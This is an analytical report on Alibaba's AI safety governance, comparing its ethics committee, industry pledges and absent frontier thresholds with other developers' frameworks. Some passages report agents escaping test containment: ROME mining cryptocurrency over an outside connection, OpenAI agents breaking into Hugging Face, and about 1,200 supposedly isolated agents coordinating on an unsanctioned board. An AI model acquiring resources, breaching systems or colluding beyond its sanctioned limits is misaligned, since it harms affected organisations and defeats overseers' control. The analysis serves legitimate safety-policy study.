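Alibaba set up its science and technology ethics committee in September 2022. Cheng Li, then the chief technology officer and the committee's first head, told Alizila, Alibaba's news site, that it aimed to be a "gatekeeper for tech innovation". The committee included seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy, as well as people from Alibaba's legal and compliance teams and its research division, DAMO Academy.

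According to Alibaba's 2025 ESG report, the committee was responsible for building a system of ethics governance, issuing policies, designing review procedures, and deploying technical tools. The chief technology officer still chaired it. Alibaba now described outside experts as an advisory team to the committee, which may mean they had lost their seats or only that the wording had changed.

Individual business units run the reviews. In 2025 their checklist covered compliance, informed consent, transparency and fairness. By 2026 the reviews covered risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment and sustainable development, and reviewers were to track risks throughout a project. They also examined model weights before open release, because an open project spreads widely and is hard to trace afterwards. That is a sound reason, and reviewing before release lets them act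 while Alibaba still controls every copy.

Neither ESG report mentions a power to block a release or halt a training run, or gives an example of a project that a review stopped. The unpublished review standards may well include such a power. However, the same reports disclose that a security expert at Alibaba Cloud can reject the design of a new cloud product outright, so Alibaba could easily have disclosed a similar power for its ethics reviewers if they had one.

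The committee's place in the company also limits it. Data security, cybersecurity and anti-corruption matters go directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Management Committee, but technology ethics goes to the Sustainability Steering Committee, which sits below the board. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* lists technology ethics as one of three working groups there, alongside supply chain management and diversity. The chief technology officer heads the technology ethics group and is also responsible for the technology it reviews.

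### The industry commitments, clause by clause

In December 2024 Alibaba was one of 17 companies that first signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The other signatories included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. There are six commitments:

1. Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source projects, and manage risk from development through to use.
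2. Test models before releasing or updating them, with specialists who try to break them.
3. Protect training data and users' data, and detect data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples.
4. Monitor and protect the hardware and software on which AI runs, test them for weaknesses, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Research the risks of frontier applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

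The baselines in the first commitment come closest to thresholds, but each company sets its own, need not publish them, and has not promised any particular response if a model crosses them.

The testing commitment covers large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly questions of reliability. The signatories did not promise to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, attack a network, copy itself or speed up AI research.

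The fourth commitment is relevant to containment because ROME's developers learned of its behaviour from a firewall. It applies to the systems on which companies deploy AI, so its wording again does not cover training. In the year to March 2026, Alibaba practised for emergencies by physically cutting the network to whole buildings at two of its data centres. It restored service within minutes, but the exercise tested continuity of service, not how to stop a rogue agent.

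Alibaba fell short of the fifth commitment at least once, when it launched Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report or model card. On the sixth, the ROME paper's few paragraphs on uncontrolled behaviour count in Alibaba's favour. Alibaba's 2025 ESG report listed the first four commitments, which cover safety teams, model testing, data protection and infrastructure security, and referred to the rest only as "among others".

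The alliance has published no penalty for companies that break the pledge. The signatories describe the pledge as industry self-regulation, subject to oversight by all stakeholders.

### The Seoul commitments and frontier safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding. Signatories promised to publish a framework, define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level.

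Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu, which is now called Z.ai. Four more joined later, two of them Chinese: 01.AI and MiniMax. Alibaba is not on the British government's list of these 20 companies, although it attended the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

Alibaba also appears not to have published a frontier safety framework by December 2026. Its governance page and ESG reports cover some of the same topics, such as safety tests before release, but set no capability thresholds. According to the 2026 report, testers keep adding questions for new threats, and developers use the results to strengthen the model. The report does not say which result would delay a launch.

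Signing the Seoul commitments is by itself weak evidence that a developer has a good safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai, which signed, a D- for its safety framework, the same grade as Alibaba. Mistral, a French company that also signed, got an F.

### One case: AI that speeds up its own development

Frameworks are easiest to compare on a single ability, and the one closest to Eddie Wu's third stage is doing AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for it, as does the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote together as a model for other developers. The table compares the 2025 versions with Alibaba's public rules.

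| Developer and document | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| The same, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, shown for example by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
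| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2 (May 2025), lower level | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals |
| The same, higher level | Progress speeds up dramatically, for example two years' worth in one | Still stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | The model has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or can replace any Google team that improves AI algorithms at similar cost | Protection against theft, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
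| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025) | A yellow line as a warning and a red line as the limit for uncontrolled AI research | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red: suspend development, deployment or both |
| Alibaba | None published | None published |

Alibaba's month-long self-improvement run would probably not have crossed the higher levels, since Alibaba gave no evidence that its models were advancing several times faster than before. Shanghai AI Laboratory found in 2025 that none of the models it tested had reached even its yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, though that was a year before the run.

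The lower levels are harder to judge. Anthropic's wording requires a model to automate all of a new researcher's work. Qwen3.8-Max reproduced a published paper in August 2026, a task such a researcher might get, but a single well-chosen project does not meet that standard. OpenAI's "High" level requires only a large boost to existing staff, which the model in the self-improvement run might have provided.

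Any of these rules would have required a company to settle the question before starting the run and record the answer. DeepMind's rule on internal use is the most relevant here, because customers had no access to the model that Alibaba was improving during that month. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to address any problems during training.

Each company decides whether its own model has crossed these thresholds, and terms such as "strong mid-career engineer" are vague enough that a company could interpret them in its own favor. OpenAI's test of progress takes months, so by the time it gave a clear result, the model would already have been doing the research for some time.

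### Frameworks do not guarantee control

Alibaba could fairly reply that the companies with the most elaborate frameworks have had the worst incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

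ROME's cryptocurrency mining was minor by comparison. All these cases began when a test or training environment failed to contain the agent, a problem that a threshold for dangerous capabilities doesn't fix.

Developers can also weaken their commitments. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company that trails the leaders, as Alibaba does on most measures, could adopt that condition and never have to pause. Axios described a wider retreat from safety pledges in July, and OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack that it would rewrite its rules.

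This is a good argument against treating a framework as proof of safety, but a much weaker one for having no framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The public embarrassment in July probably had a lot to do with these decisions, and its effect can't be separated from the framework's. Still, the framework gave OpenAI a written level to measure the model against and a written reason to stop.

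Publishing a policy also lets outsiders see when a company changes it. Journalists could report that Anthropic had weakened its pledge because they could compare the old and new versions. If Alibaba relaxed an internal rule on autonomous training runs, nobody outside the company would know the rule had existed. Outsiders also can't tell whether ROME led Alibaba to adopt such a rule.

### The AI Safety Index

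The best-known comparison of AI companies' safety work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the summer edition, published in July, Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, the same grade as in winter 2025. It scored 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ and a score of 2.66, and Z.ai scored 0.88. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored lower than Alibaba, and all three got an F.

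| Category | Indicators | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | F | C+ | F | F |
| Current harms | 9 | C- | B- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | D- | B- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | D- | B | F | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | D | B+ | D | D- |

Alibaba's best grade was for current harms, the category closest to its work on filters, where it beat Meta and xAI. It failed risk assessment and existential safety. Existential safety covers catastrophic outcomes such as the loss of control over very capable systems. Six of the nine companies failed that category and the highest grade was a D+, so the leaders' advantage there is small.

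Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades using 37 indicators. According to Axios, they relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, plus a survey from the institute. Alibaba did not answer the survey. The index therefore measures the safety work that a company discloses, and a firm that tested carefully in private would score badly. More than a quarter of the indicators concern information sharing.

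This method puts Alibaba at a disadvantage in some ways that have little to do with safety. Much of its material is in Chinese, and reviewers might miss an internal standard that the company mentions only on page 119 of a long ESG report. But Alibaba could have described unpublished work in the survey, which it declined to complete. The institute's campaigning presumably also influenced what it chose to measure. The grade is therefore good evidence that Alibaba has given the public little reason for confidence about loss of control, but weaker evidence of how dangerous its models are.

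### Does Chinese law explain the pattern?

One explanation for the pattern is that Alibaba does what the law requires. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An AI company that breaks these rules can lose its right to operate.

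The national standard on generative AI security spells out how to comply. Its predecessor, a February 2024 technical document, lists 31 risks to test for, in groups such as political content, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The list does not include an AI system escaping control. The document also tells providers, in a general passage, to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it includes no test for these abilities. According to Alibaba's *Business integrity*, Qwen was among the first models to gain enhanced-level certification under the new standard.

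Guidance on loss of control is much looser. The standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as voluntary national guidance. The framework warns that AI may one day acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control from people. ROME's use of processors and an outside connection resembles the acquisition of outside resources, on a small scale.

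But the framework does little to address this danger. It classes loss of control as an ethical risk, and its two countermeasures for ethical risks are to prevent discrimination and to ensure that AI used in government, critical infrastructure and other vital sectors has effective emergency controls. A company that trains agents on its own servers might not need to do anything under these measures. A second version in September 2025 added the prevention of loss of control to its principles, but it is still guidance.

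In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that China had not imposed binding frontier safety requirements on its developers. They thought Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

Several of Alibaba's actions fit this explanation well. Its rule on inferring emotions follows a European ban. China requires labels on AI-generated content, and Alibaba describes its visible and hidden labels in detail and reports 43 patents in the field. Alibaba also set up its ethics committee six months after China's State Council told organisations working in sensitive areas of AI to create one.

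Law can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, when American law did not require them. Zhipu is subject to the same Chinese rules as Alibaba but signed the Seoul commitments. And two of the companies that scored below Alibaba in the index, xAI and Mistral, are not Chinese.

### Customers, leaders and unpublished work

Companies will also pay for filtering. A bank with a chatbot on its website, for example, will buy a guard that keeps the chatbot from insulting customers or breaking the law. Alibaba announced the safety controls for agents on its Bailian platform in a May 2026 press release about new chips and cloud services, presenting them as another selling point. As customers have moved from chatbots to agents, Alibaba has started to offer sandboxes and permission systems as well.

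Customer demand explains why Alibaba's best control work is in its products and why so little of that work covers the company's own training. Customers can't see training runs and don't directly benefit from safer ones. But American companies have similar customers, so demand alone doesn't explain why Anthropic publishes thresholds for automated research and Alibaba doesn't.

The difference may be due to the companies' leaders. In his letter for the latest ESG report, reproduced on Alibaba's *Ratings & Awards* page, Eddie Wu writes that the positive effects of AI "will substantially outweigh the challenges". He argues that companies will be able to measure energy use and services more precisely, and that education and healthcare should become fairer. He doesn't mention loss of control in the letter, though Alibaba's policy researchers did in 2024.

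Alibaba's structure is stronger evidence of what its chief executive privately expects than a cheerful letter to investors, because the structure affects who hears about problems. If Alibaba's leaders saw a runaway agent as a serious business risk, they would have good reason to send such matters to the board committee that already handles cybersecurity. Sending them to the sustainability group suggests that they see AI ethics mainly as a matter of reputation and social responsibility, though the arrangement may simply date from 2022, before agents were a product.

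The last possibility is that Alibaba does more than it publishes, or leaves the subject to others. It has certainly done some unpublished work. It has not released detailed results from its tests of Qwen4-Max for dangerous uses, and its ESG report doesn't include the full text of its security rules for AI technology. The company also reports joint research with Tsinghua University on agent safety, a joint laboratory with Zhejiang University, and work with Shanghai AI Laboratory on drafting standards.

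Much of China's work on frontier risks takes place in such institutions. Singer and colleagues report that Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry test models, sometimes for catastrophic risks, but that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. CnAISDA, the association that represents these bodies abroad, did not test models itself.

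Even a good institute can't replace the developer, because it can test a released model but can't access a training run unless the company allows it. Singer and colleagues describe nothing that would let it stop one. Only ROME's developers could see what the agent was doing, and their paper does not mention reporting the incident to any outside body.

Alibaba could easily settle part of this question by publishing its security rules for AI technology. If the rules cover training runs and specify who can halt one and under what conditions, the company has been doing more than its critics can see. If they cover only offices and finished products, the engineers in charge of its next self-improvement run will have to rely on their own judgement.
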